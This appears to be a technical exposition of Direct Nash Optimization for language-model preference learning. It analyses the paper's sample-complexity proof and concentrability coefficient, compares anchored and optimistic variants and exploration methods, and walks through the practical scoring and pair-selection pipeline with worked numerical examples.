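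$$L(y) = \log \pi_{t+1}^{\star}(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{t+1}(y \mid x),$$

which is zero wherever the learned policy agrees with the target.

The proof starts from the training loss, which compares the target $p = \sigma(\Delta_t^{\star})$ with the prediction $q = \sigma(\Delta_{\pi,t})$ for each pair. Even a perfect prediction has some cross-entropy loss, so the quantity to bound is the excess over that minimum, $p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. By standard results for this loss, the best-fitting policy has an average excess of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. (The paper's equation omits the subtraction and so bounds a quantity that is never positive, but the next step needs a bound on the excess.) By Pinsker's inequality, the excess is at least $(p-q)^2/2$, so the squared error $(p-q)^2$ is small too. A further standard argument extends this from the sampled pairs to the distribution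 they came from.

The proof then inverts the logistic function $\sigma$, which flattens out for large inputs, so a small error in $q$ can correspond to a large error in $\Delta_{\pi,t}$. This effect is limited because differences between win rates lie between $-1$ and $1$ and boundedness restricts $\Delta_{\pi,t}$. Rosset and colleagues conclude that inverting $\sigma$ multiplies the error by at most $\eta R_{\max}/(1-\sigma(1))$, or about $3.7\,\eta R_{\max}$.

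The error in the reward difference is also an error in log-ratios, because $\Delta_t^{\star} - \Delta_{\pi,t} = \eta\,(L(y_1) - L(y_2))$. The two factors of $\eta$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \mu_1,\; y_2 \sim \mu_2}\big[(L(y_1) - L(y_2))^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the policies that wrote the two responses in each training pair, and $\lesssim$ ignores constants.

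So the learned policy is accurate on responses like those in the training data. The theorem needs accuracy on the responses that the target and the learned policy would give, and $C_t$ converts one into the other:

$$C_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_{t+1}^{\star},\; y_2 \sim \pi_{t+1}}\big[(L(y_1) - L(y_2))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \mu_1,\; y_2 \sim \mu_2}\big[(L(y_1) - L(y_2))^2\big]}.$$

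The last step works because the numerator draws one response from the target and the other from the learned policy. For a given prompt, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(y_1)^2] + \mathbb{E}[L(y_2)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[L(y_1)]\,\mathbb{E}[L(y_2)].$$

The average of $L$ under the target is the KL divergence from the target to the learned policy, so it is never negative. The average under the learned policy is minus the reverse divergence, so it is never positive. The product of these two averages is therefore never positive, and subtracting it cannot reduce the total. So the numerator is at least the sum of the two mean squares, which is small only if the policies are close in total variation.

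### The concentrability coefficient in a small case

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and A beats B 90% of the time. The current policy answers A 40% of the time, and $\eta = 0.5$. The win rates of A and B against the current policy then differ by 0.4, and the target policy answers A about 60% of the time. Suppose also that the learned policy gets halfway to the target and answers A 50% of the time.

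If both draws give the same response, $L(y_1) - L(y_2)$ is zero. If the draws differ, the square of this difference always has the same value, which cancels from the fraction. $C_t$ is then 50%, the chance that the target and the learned policy give different responses, divided by the chance that a training pair contains both A and B.

| How often the sampler writes A | Pairs containing both responses | $C_t$ |
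|---|---|---|
| 40% (the current policy) | 48% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 18% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 250 |

A pair of identical responses contains no information. It takes about two pairs on average to get one with two different responses when the current policy is the sampler, and about 50 when the sampler writes A 1% of the time. The two values of $C_t$ have the same ratio.

If the sampler never produces A, $C_t$ is infinite, and the loss does not constrain how often the learned policy produces A. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a related result for DPO on a fixed dataset. Unless the dataset covers every response that policies in the class might produce, DPO has no performance guarantee and may favour responses that are not in the data.

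In the worst case, $C_t$ could be as large as the largest ratio between a pair's probability under the target and learned policies and its probability under the sampler. In the 1% row, this ratio is nearly 3,000, but $C_t$ is only 25. Rosset and colleagues also expect $C_t$ to stay well below the worst case, since fine-tuning does not change a language model's behaviour very much. They do not measure it, which would be hard because the definition includes the target and the learned policy, and nobody has these when choosing the pairs. In their appendix, they handle this by requiring one constant that works for every policy the algorithm could produce.

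### The case for sampling from the current policy

If one response came from the target and the other from the learned policy, $C_t$ would equal 1. Neither policy is available before training, but the current policy is close to both if the update is small. Rosset and colleagues therefore recommend sampling both responses from the current policy or a policy close to it.

Direct Nash Optimization also discusses rejection sampling, which draws responses from $\pi_t$ and discards some of them so that the rest follow the target distribution. This gives better pairs but wastes the discarded responses. The paper estimates that this waste is about as large a disadvantage as the higher $C_t$ from using $\pi_t$ directly, so there is little reason to prefer rejection sampling.

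*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument by showing that the optimum of a KL-penalized objective always stays within a bounded probability ratio of its reference policy. For DNO's target, the ratio to $\pi_t$ lies between $e^{-1/\eta}$ and $e^{1/\eta}$ for every response. Combined with boundedness, this gives $C_t \le e^{1/\eta + R_{\max}}$ when both responses come from $\pi_t$. This bound is about 55 for $\eta = 0.5$ and $R_{\max} = 2$, but about 485 million for $\eta = 0.1$ and $R_{\max} = 10$. The case for on-policy sampling therefore depends on $C_t$ typically being much smaller than the bound.

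Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward uses almost the same loss, but Rosset and colleagues say that the two responses should then come from different distributions, because a reward model has to be accurate enough to guide a later search for a better policy, whereas DNO only has to fit the next policy, which is nearby. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which they cite for this contrast, notes that the original DPO paper did not consider where the two responses come from. Rosset and colleagues believe that theirs is the first theoretical result to show the importance of on-policy sampling outside policy-optimization methods such as PPO.

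However, their argument covers only the next step. An excellent response that $\pi_t$ almost never writes stays rare in the target, so it barely affects $C_t$. Every update can then be accurate while training never finds that response. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that a related method with only on-policy sampling can need exponentially many samples.

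When the current policy does write good responses often enough to learn from, repeated sampling has a clear advantage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO with fresh samples in each round. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. Each round brings the sampler closer to the final policy, so the next batch is more informative. A learner with a fixed dataset needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the initial coverage coefficient to get within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that policy. With fresh samples, the coverage coefficient is multiplied only by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

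Kim and colleagues also tested this on summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Five rounds of fresh samples gave large gains, but with five passes over the first round's data, performance levelled off early and then declined. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds raised the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over a fixed dataset. These experiments used a reward model as annotator and kept the original model as the reference policy, so they support on-policy sampling in general more than DNO.

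### A gap in the slope step

The step that undoes the logistic function contains an error. The correction below comes from calculating the slope directly, not from the paper.

Write $a = \Delta_t^{\star}$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, and $b = \Delta_{\pi,t}$, and let $B$ be the largest possible size of $b$. Rosset and colleagues take $B = \eta R_{\max}$ and use the inequality

$$|a - b| \;\le\; \frac{B}{1-\sigma(1)}\,|\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)|.$$

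For $B = 3$, the largest ratio of $|a-b|$ to $|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)|$ is 9.0, safely below the 11.2 that the formula allows. For $B = 1$, the largest ratio is 5.1, but the formula allows only 3.7. The inequality holds only when $B$ exceeds about 1.6. Below that, a constant of about 6 is enough, but this constant has no factor of $\eta$ to cancel the one in $\eta\,(L(y_1)-L(y_2))$. The bound becomes

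$$O\!\left(\frac{C_t \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\eta^2 N}\right).$$

(There is also a missing factor of two. Since $b$ is $\eta$ times the difference of two log-ratios, each of size up to $R_{\max}$, the right value is $B = 2\eta R_{\max}$. This changes the constants and moves the threshold to $\eta R_{\max} \approx 0.8$.)

Realizability implies that $R_{\max} \ge \Delta/(2\eta)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference in win rates. So $1/\eta^2$ can be much larger than $R_{\max}^2$ only when all the win rates are nearly equal.

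With exact win rates, a shorter argument also proves the theorem as stated. The training targets then contain no noise, and some policy in the class matches all of them, so the best-fitting policy matches every training pair exactly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy in the class that matches all $N$ sampled pairs is wrong on at most a fraction $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ of all pairs. On those pairs, $L(y_1)-L(y_2)$ is at most $4R_{\max}$ in size, so the mean squared error is at most $16R_{\max}^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, which does not depend on $\eta$. This argument fails when the win rates are noisy estimates, as they are in practical DNO.

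Kim and colleagues use the same absence of noise to prove a faster rate. They study a closely related regression onto exact reward differences and measure coverage by average absolute deviations instead of squares. Their error then falls as $1/N$, whereas Theorem 1 gives this rate only for the squared error. Rosset and colleagues call the error "tightly bounded" but prove no matching lower bound.

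### Errors over several updates

Theorem 1 compares $\pi_{t+1}$ with the exact update of $\pi_t$. It does not bound how far a whole run strays from the sequence of exact updates. Swamy and colleagues' argument shows that the average of the policies would converge if every update were exact. Rosset and colleagues "expect" the errors from Theorem 1 to be additive on top of that guarantee, but they do not prove it.

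The proof would need more than a bound on total variation, because the no-regret argument adds up changes in the logarithm of a response's probability, and large changes in that logarithm barely affect total variation when the response is rare. Suppose an update should leave a response at 0.1% probability but training cuts it to one in a billion. The total variation error can be as small as 0.001, even though the response's probability is a million times too low. With $\eta = 0.5$, an exact update raises the response's odds relative to any other response by a factor of at most 7.4, so recovery takes at least seven updates.

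There is a proof for a similar algorithm. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, also fit differences in log-ratios to differences in reward, but with a squared loss. They assume that the mean squared error of each fit is at most $\epsilon$ on the distribution of the training pairs. After $T$ iterations, at least one of the policies has an average reward within

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C\,\epsilon}\right)$$

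of any comparison policy. $C$ is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probabilities and those of the policy that supplies the second response in each pair. The term with $\epsilon$ does not grow with $T$, so the errors don't pile up. This theorem is about a fixed reward function, and Gao and colleagues extend the analysis to cyclic preferences in an appendix. It makes the expectation about DNO plausible, though DNO's moving reward and different loss would still need their own proof.

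Gao and colleagues also criticize earlier analyses, including DNO's, for assuming that the fit is accurate for every possible response. This criticism applies to DNO's convergence claim, which requires exact updates, but not to Theorem 1, which requires accuracy only on average.

The problem is easier if the preferences are estimated only once. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) studies games with a KL penalty in which the learner estimates the preferences from a fixed dataset and then solves the estimated game by self-play. Its bound has one term for the statistical error and another for the error from stopping self-play after $T$ steps. The second term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T+1}$. DNO collects new data and fits a new policy in every iteration, so it cannot separate the two errors this way.

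### What changes with a neural network

Realizability is a strong assumption for a language model. The target multiplies the probability of each complete response by $e^{r_t/\eta}$, but the model writes one token at a time. To match the target exactly, it would have to reweight every possible next token by the average of $e^{r_t/\eta}$ over $\pi_t$'s possible continuations from that token. A large network may approximate this well, and Gao and colleagues consider a small fitting error reasonable for transformers, but even unlimited data doesn't guarantee an exact match.

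Repeated exact updates also generally keep producing new policies, and a finite class cannot contain them all. Nan and colleagues therefore relax the assumption, requiring the class to contain the exact update only for policies that are not already close to equilibrium.

When the class does not contain the target, the mix of pairs affects both the result and the amount of data needed. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example in which DPO lowers the policy's expected reward even with unlimited data from true Bradley-Terry preferences. Changing how often each pair appears can reverse the outcome. The data in this example cover every response, so good coverage cannot make up for a failure of realizability.

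Boundedness is less of a problem in principle, because a network's probabilities are never exactly zero. But $R_{\max}$ may be large, since log-ratios add up over tokens. If an update changes each token's log-probability by 0.1 in the same direction, the log-ratio of a 300-token response changes by 30, so $R_{\max}^2$ is at least 900. Gao and colleagues measured KL divergences of about 27 to 64 between trained summarization models and their starting points. A KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the maximum log-ratio must be at least as large. But these figures cover entire training runs, and a single update may move the policy much less.

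The size of the class is a bigger obstacle. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ could be as large as 78 billion. The bound would then be uninformative without tens of billions of pairs, since total variation distance never exceeds 1. Counting parameter settings greatly overstates how flexible a network is during fine-tuning. Rosset and colleagues note that similar results hold for infinite classes, and Kim and colleagues replace the count with the pseudodimension, a measure of how many arbitrary patterns a class can fit. No one has computed a useful value of such a measure for the models DNO trains.

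The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, whereas a real run stops after one or a few passes over the data. Tsai and colleagues conclude that neither realizability nor a small $C_t$ is guaranteed for a neural policy. They also point out that each iteration's responses come from the policy at the start of that iteration, so the data become less on-policy as training proceeds. In their own runs, they lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so the sampler differed from $\pi_t$ even at the start, and some responses that $\pi_t$ could give never appeared in the training pairs.

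## Getting the last policy to converge: the anchored version and later results

In a game with cycles, DNO's individual policies drift away from equilibrium and only their average converges. Appendix A of the DNO paper gives a modified algorithm, based on Nash-MD, whose last policy should converge (last-iterate convergence), but Rosset and colleagues did not use it for their benchmark results. Later papers achieve last-iterate convergence in other ways, but they also change the update, so none of these guarantees covers DNO as published.

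### Adding an anchor

The modified game charges each player for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + \tau\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The opponent's penalty raises the player's payoff by the same amount, so the two payoffs still add up to one. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. DNO already has a KL penalty, weighted by $\eta$, but it measures the distance from $\pi_t$, which changes as the policy is updated, while the penalty in this game measures the distance from a fixed reference model.

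In the algorithm, the anchor appears as a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_t^\tau(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\tau/\eta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\tau/\eta}.$$

This is a weighted average of log-probabilities, with weight $\tau/\eta$ on the reference. The exponential update then starts from the mixture instead of from $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t^\tau(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}.$$

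In Algorithm 3, Rosset and colleagues define the reward $r_t$ as the win rate against one of two opponents. Option I, labeled "for on-average convergence", uses $\pi_t$, as before. Option II, labeled "for last-iteration convergence", uses the mixture, as in Nash-MD.

The label on Option I understates its convergence guarantee. Munos and colleagues report that Shani and colleagues (2024) proved last-iterate convergence for the same rule, at a speed that depends on the inverse of the smallest non-zero probability in the reference model. For a 300-token response with an average probability of one half per token, that inverse is about $10^{90}$. The Nash-MD bound does not include this factor.

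The training loss barely changes. The mixture replaces $\pi_t$ in the log-ratios, and its normalizer cancels as before, so the quantity to fit is

$$\eta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)} - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

Algorithm 4 is the practical counterpart. It samples responses from the mixture, grades and filters them as in practical DNO, and applies the DPO loss with the mixture as the reference policy. (Algorithm 3 as printed still returns the average of all policies under both options, which defeats the purpose of Option II.)

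### The cyclic game with an anchor

Take the same three-response game and starting policy as before, with a uniform reference, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so that the reference gets a weight of 0.2. One update under Option II gives:

| Response | $\pi_t$ | Mixture $\pi_t^\tau$ | Win rate against the mixture | $\pi_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.495 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0.403 | 0.253 |
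| C | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.563 | 0.252 |

The KL distance from the uniform Nash policy falls from 0.070 to 0.053. Mixing in the reference as an anchor cuts it to 0.045, and the exponential step, which still pushes the policy outward, adds back 0.008. Option I also reduces the distance, to 0.057.

After ten updates under Option II, the policy is (0.297, 0.380, 0.323), and its strongest opponent beats it 52.3% of the time. Without the anchor, the last policy lost to its strongest opponent 62.4% of the time, and the mixture of all eleven policies lost to its strongest opponent 55.2% of the time.

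A weak anchor isn't enough, however. With $\eta = 0.5$, a policy close to the uniform policy still moves away from it if $\tau$ is below about 0.046. With $\tau = 0.01$, $\eta$ would have to be at least 2.7, which makes every step less than a fifth as large as with $\eta = 0.5$.

The general theorem has the same trade-off. In DNO's notation, Munos and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\tau^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big) D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\tau^* \,\|\, \pi_t) + \frac{2}{\eta^2},$$

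where $\pi_\tau^*$ is the equilibrium of the penalized game. With a fixed $\eta$, this bound never falls below $2/(\eta\tau)$, which is 40 in the example and so says nothing. To make the distance go to zero, Munos and colleagues increase $\eta$ in every iteration, to $\tau(t+2)/2$, and the distance after $T$ iterations is then at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Algorithm 3 takes a single fixed $\eta$, so it would need this schedule to inherit the guarantee. Even then, with $\tau = 0.1$ it takes about 16,000 iterations to guarantee a KL distance of 0.05. The example got there in two updates, so the bound is very pessimistic for small games.

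### What the anchor costs

The last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, but that equilibrium may lose to some policies in the original game. In the example, the two equilibria coincide only because the reference is uniform. With (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference and $\tau = 0.1$, the penalized equilibrium is about (0.388, 0.267, 0.345), and always answering C beats it 54.9% of the time. With $\tau = 0.01$, C's advantage shrinks to about half a percentage point.

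The penalized equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi_\tau^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_\tau^* \mid x)/\tau}.$$

Training can therefore change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, about 22,000 for $\tau = 0.1$, however many iterations it runs. Without the anchor, successive updates can change the odds without limit.

The definition of equilibrium also implies that no single response $y$ can beat $\pi_\tau^*$ more often than $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tau \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. For the 300-token response, this bound keeps the advantage below five percentage points only if $\tau$ is less than 0.00024. The anchor would then be far too weak to stabilize updates of ordinary size.

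Developers may still want the restriction for other reasons. Munos and colleagues introduced it for cases where the preference model is only accurate near the reference, or where the reference is known to be safe.

### Sampling from the mixture

Option II needs responses from $\pi_t^\tau$, both as opponents and, in Algorithm 4, as training data. Two language models can easily score a finished response, but sampling exactly from their mixture would require a normalizer over all possible responses. Rosset and colleagues suggest the workaround that Munos and colleagues use, mixing the models one token at a time. At each position, the program averages the two models' log-probabilities for the next token, renormalizes and samples.

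Token-level mixing requires running two models during generation, and its distribution is not quite the same as the exact mixture's. The exact mixture gives less weight to an opening if the two models assign different probabilities to its continuations, whereas token-level mixing uses only the next-token probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that a mixed opponent helps in practice. In the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge, a policy trained against a mixture with weight 0.125 on the starting model beat one trained by plain self-play 59.2% of the time and one trained only against the starting model 83.7% of the time. But with weight 0.25, the win rate against plain self-play was only 50.4%, and they had not tuned the methods separately.

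### Convergence without an anchor

Chen and colleagues avoid the penalty, and hence the shifted equilibrium, by using a different update, optimistic multiplicative weights. It keeps a base policy $\hat\pi_t$ and takes two steps from it in each iteration:

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \hat\pi_t(y)\, e^{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_{t-1})/\eta}, \qquad \hat\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \hat\pi_t(y)\, e^{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)/\eta}.$$

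The first step is provisional and uses the previous opponent's win rates. The second starts again from the same base policy but uses win rates against the provisional policy. In the cyclic game with $\eta = 1$, the provisional step from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is the ordinary DNO update, and it raises the KL distance from 0.0702 to 0.0734. A's advantage is smaller at the provisional policy, and the second step lowers the distance from 0.0702 to 0.0673.

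Chen and colleagues prove that the base policy converges linearly to a Nash policy of the original game, which means that its KL distance eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The theorem has these conditions:

- Some Nash policy must give every response a positive probability.
- In DNO's notation, $\eta$ must be more than twice the largest distance of any preference probability from one half. In the cyclic game, this means $\eta > 0.8$.
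- The linear rate begins only after a burn-in period. The bound on its length grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the limiting Nash policy.
- The win rates must be exact.

The condition on the Nash policy rules out most language tasks. It implies that every response, including gibberish, wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium. A single response that loses to all the others violates it, and so do Bradley-Terry preferences unless all the scores are equal. The burn-in bound is also enormous for large games. With a thousand equally likely responses, the sixth power alone is $10^{18}$. Chen and colleagues believe that their bound is far from tight. But they cite a proof by Cai and colleagues (2024) that methods of this type can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two options per player, so the speed has to depend on the game in some way.

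Their experiments used randomly generated games, with 10 responses for policies stored as tables and 100 for neural networks. The optimistic update converged linearly in the 10-response games and outperformed the other methods when the policies were neural networks. Three methods that solve an inner training problem in each iteration to fit a new policy failed to converge with ten inner steps. DNO was not among them, but it has the same nested structure. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to fine-tune a language model. A DNO version of their update would have to fit both a provisional policy and a new base policy in each iteration.

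Two other methods, MPO and EGPO, also have last-iterate guarantees. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, MPO takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ steps to bring the best opponent's advantage below a small $\delta$, while EGPO takes on the order of $1/\delta$.

Convergence is much slower when players see only the outcomes of the options they play, a setting closer to grading sampled responses. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) cites an earlier rate of $T^{-1/8}$ for matrix games. Halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds at that rate and 16 times as many at the rate in the paper's title.

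### When the policy never samples the better response

A convergent update is of little use if the data never include the responses that matter. Nan and colleagues prove this for INPO, a self-play method from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). INPO has the same target as Option I of the anchored DNO, but fits it with a squared loss on preference pairs, without estimating a win rate for each response.

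The hard case has one prompt and three responses. Response $a$ always beats $b$, $b$ always beats $c$, and $a$ and $c$ tie. The reference model gives $a$ and $c$ with probability $\epsilon = e^{-1/(4\tau)}$ each, and $b$ the rest of the time. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the penalized equilibrium approaches three quarters $a$ and one quarter $c$, so it almost never gives $b$, the reference model's usual answer.

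INPO starts at the reference and draws both responses of each pair from the current policy. As long as every draw is $b$, the loss is the same for every policy, so training doesn't change the model. With $\tau = 0.01$, $\epsilon$ is about 1 in 72 billion, and INPO has at least an even chance of learning nothing from nine billion pairs. The number of pairs it needs grows exponentially in $1/\tau$.

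The exponential comes from how Nan and colleagues choose the reference model. A smaller $\tau$ lets the equilibrium favour responses that are rarer in the reference, so they choose a smaller $\epsilon$ to match. For a fixed reference model, the waiting time is roughly $1/\epsilon$ regardless of $\tau$. The example also has only one prompt, whereas a real model might learn to give answers like $a$ from other prompts where it samples them more often.

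DNO can have the same problem if all its training responses come from the student. The proof does not depend on the squared loss, because pairs of identical responses provide no training signal under DNO's loss either. But practical DNO also adds a teacher response to each prompt's candidates, so the theorem does not cover it. The teacher solves the exploration problem only when it gives the better answer, $a$, because the first batch then contains a pair in which $a$ beats $b$. If the teacher also answers $b$, the student learns nothing, and if the teacher answers $c$, the student only learns to avoid $c$.

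Nan and colleagues' own solution, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), searches for informative responses. It trains a second policy, the explorer, to produce responses where the current policy and some alternative still disagree strongly and the existing data do little to constrain that disagreement. Each training pair contains one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. ENPO also rewards the new policy for keeping its predecessor's recent responses likely, which stabilizes the update.

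With these changes, total regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the exponential dependence on $1/\tau$ disappears. The guarantee still requires a finite policy class that contains the exact updates, and the number of samples per iteration grows as $t^3$. It applies only to the average of the policies or the best one among them, so ENPO does not guarantee that the last policy converges.

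For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the explorer's optimization with a DPO-style training step and call the result DENPO. They ran it and INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each. The LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and averaged over three runs, depend strongly on the step size:

| Step size relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
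|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

The starting model scored 28.6%, so INPO with the largest steps did worse than no training. With each method at its best setting, DENPO led by only 2.1 points and used about twice as many GPU-hours per iteration. Training INPO for longer did not close the gap, however. In a single run with GPT-4o mini as judge, three iterations of DENPO reached 57.9%, while six iterations of INPO, which used similar compute, reached 45.6%. INPO's best earlier checkpoint reached 54.0%.

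The two methods differ in both sampling and the stabilizing term, and the pattern in the table suggests that stability accounts for much of the difference in results. The annotator was a reward model, so these runs did not test whether either method can handle cyclic preferences.

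## One prompt through the practical algorithm: grading and large-margin pairs

Practical DNO, Algorithm 2 in the paper, uses graded answers instead of exact win rates. The example below applies its steps to one of the paper's prompts, "When will the earth run out of fresh water?", using invented scores.

### Six answers and one grading query

The student, currently the policy $\pi_t$, writes five answers. Rosset and colleagues sample them at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. The sixth candidate is the gold response, written by GPT-4 Turbo. A simple detector marks any student answer full of repeated phrases as an automatic negative.

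Algorithm 2 as printed ranks the six answers by their pairwise win rates. That would take 15 comparisons per prompt, or 30 if the annotator saw each pair in both orders. To save calls, Rosset and colleagues put all six answers into one query and ask GPT-4 Turbo to score each of them. They adapted the rubric from Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which the student grades its own answers. A response earns one point for each of these criteria:

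1. It reads as an answer, without endless repetition or unrelated questions.
2. It is relevant and gives some information.
3. It covers a substantial part of the question without rambling.
4. It answers nearly all of the question correctly and directly, with few errors and little padding.
5. It is entirely correct and covers every part of the question in a succinct, organized way.
6. It is also perfectly tailored to the question and reflects expert knowledge, with no unnecessary words.

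Four of the six criteria require brevity. The prompt instructs the annotator to write a justification of up to 100 words before each score. Tsai and colleagues kept the rubric but dropped the justifications, so their annotator returns only scores.

Batched grading is cheap, but GPT-4o, which Tsai and colleagues used as the annotator in most of their runs, occasionally returned fewer scores than there were answers or numbered them inconsistently. Tsai and colleagues discarded these replies, so the affected prompts produced no training pairs. They always listed the gold response last, so any bias for or against the last position affects it every time.

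### From scores to training pairs

Suppose the student's answers score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the gold response scores 5. The preferred response in a pair must score 5 or 6. The rejected one must score at least 2 points lower, or at least 1 point lower if the student wrote the preferred response.

The student's best answer can therefore be paired with all five others. Its second answer, with a 5, is preferred to the 4 and to both 3s. The gold response also has a 5, but it needs a two-point lead, so it is preferred only to the two 3s. The result is ten pairs:

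- seven with one student answer preferred to another,
- one with a student answer preferred to the gold response,
- two with the gold response preferred to a student answer.

Rosset and colleagues relax the margin because the teacher's answers rarely score below 5, and on a scale that ends at 6, no student answer can beat a 5 by two points. Their rule also covers pairs where both answers are the student's, although this reason doesn't apply to them. Tsai and colleagues relax the margin only when a student answer beats the gold response. Their version drops two of the ten pairs: the student's 6 over its 5, and its 5 over its 4.

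The rule also selects prompts, because a prompt contributes nothing if no answer scores 5 or if all six answers get the same score. A hard prompt where the gold response scores 5 and the student's answers score 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 produces four pairs, all with the gold response preferred. A prompt can produce at most twelve pairs. The loss averages over pairs, so prompts with more pairs have more influence on training.

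Each pair then enters the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. The reference policy is $\pi_t$, the policy at the start of the iteration.

The student makes at most one pass over the new pairs, together with some pairs kept from earlier iterations.

### How the win rate enters without being computed

The expected win rate $r_t$ does not appear in this loss. Rosset and colleagues say that the algorithm uses it only implicitly, through the sampling and the choice of pairs. Their estimate of a response's win rate is the share of the other five candidates that it beats. If the scores decide each comparison and a tie counts as half a win, the example gives:

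| Response | Score | Estimated win rate | Net count, all unequal pairs | Net count, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 6 | 1.0 | +5 | +5 |
| Student 2 | 5 | 0.7 | +2 | +2 |
| Gold response | 5 | 0.7 | +2 | +1 |
| Student 3 | 4 | 0.4 | −1 | −2 |
| Students 4 and 5 (each) | 3 | 0.1 | −4 | −3 |

A response's net count is the number of pairs in which it is preferred minus the number in which it is rejected. At the start of an iteration, the policy equals its own reference, so $g = 0$ for every pair. As Tsai and colleagues point out, each pair then has the same gradient weight of one half, whether the scores differ by one point or by five. The first training step therefore pushes each response's log-probability up or down in proportion to its net count.

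With all 13 unequal pairs, the net count is exactly ten times the difference between the estimated win rate and one half. For a small step, the ideal update also changes each log-probability in proportion to this difference. So even with hard labels, training starts in the right direction, to the extent that the estimates are accurate. The filter removes three pairs, which slightly distorts the counts.

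The estimates are rough. For a response with a true win rate of 50%, an estimate from five independent comparisons has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Every student answer is also compared with the gold response, whereas the definition of $r_t$ takes all opponents from $\pi_t$.

### Why the filter exists

Ideal DNO trains each pair toward a soft target, $\sigma(\Delta_t^{\star})$, where $\Delta_t^{\star}$ is the difference between the two responses' win rates. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this target never exceeds $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. For a gold response preferred to a response graded 3, the estimated difference is 0.6 and the target is about 0.65. Practical DNO sets the target to 1 instead, because Rosset and colleagues doubt that a developer can estimate the soft target accurately.

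Rescaling helps. If we multiply both $r_t$ and $\eta$ by a constant $c$, the ratio $r_t/\eta$ stays the same and so does the target policy. The soft target, however, becomes $\sigma(c\,\Delta_t^{\star})$, which can be close to 1:

| Difference in win rates | $c = 1$ | $c = 5$ | $c = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.99 | >0.9999 |

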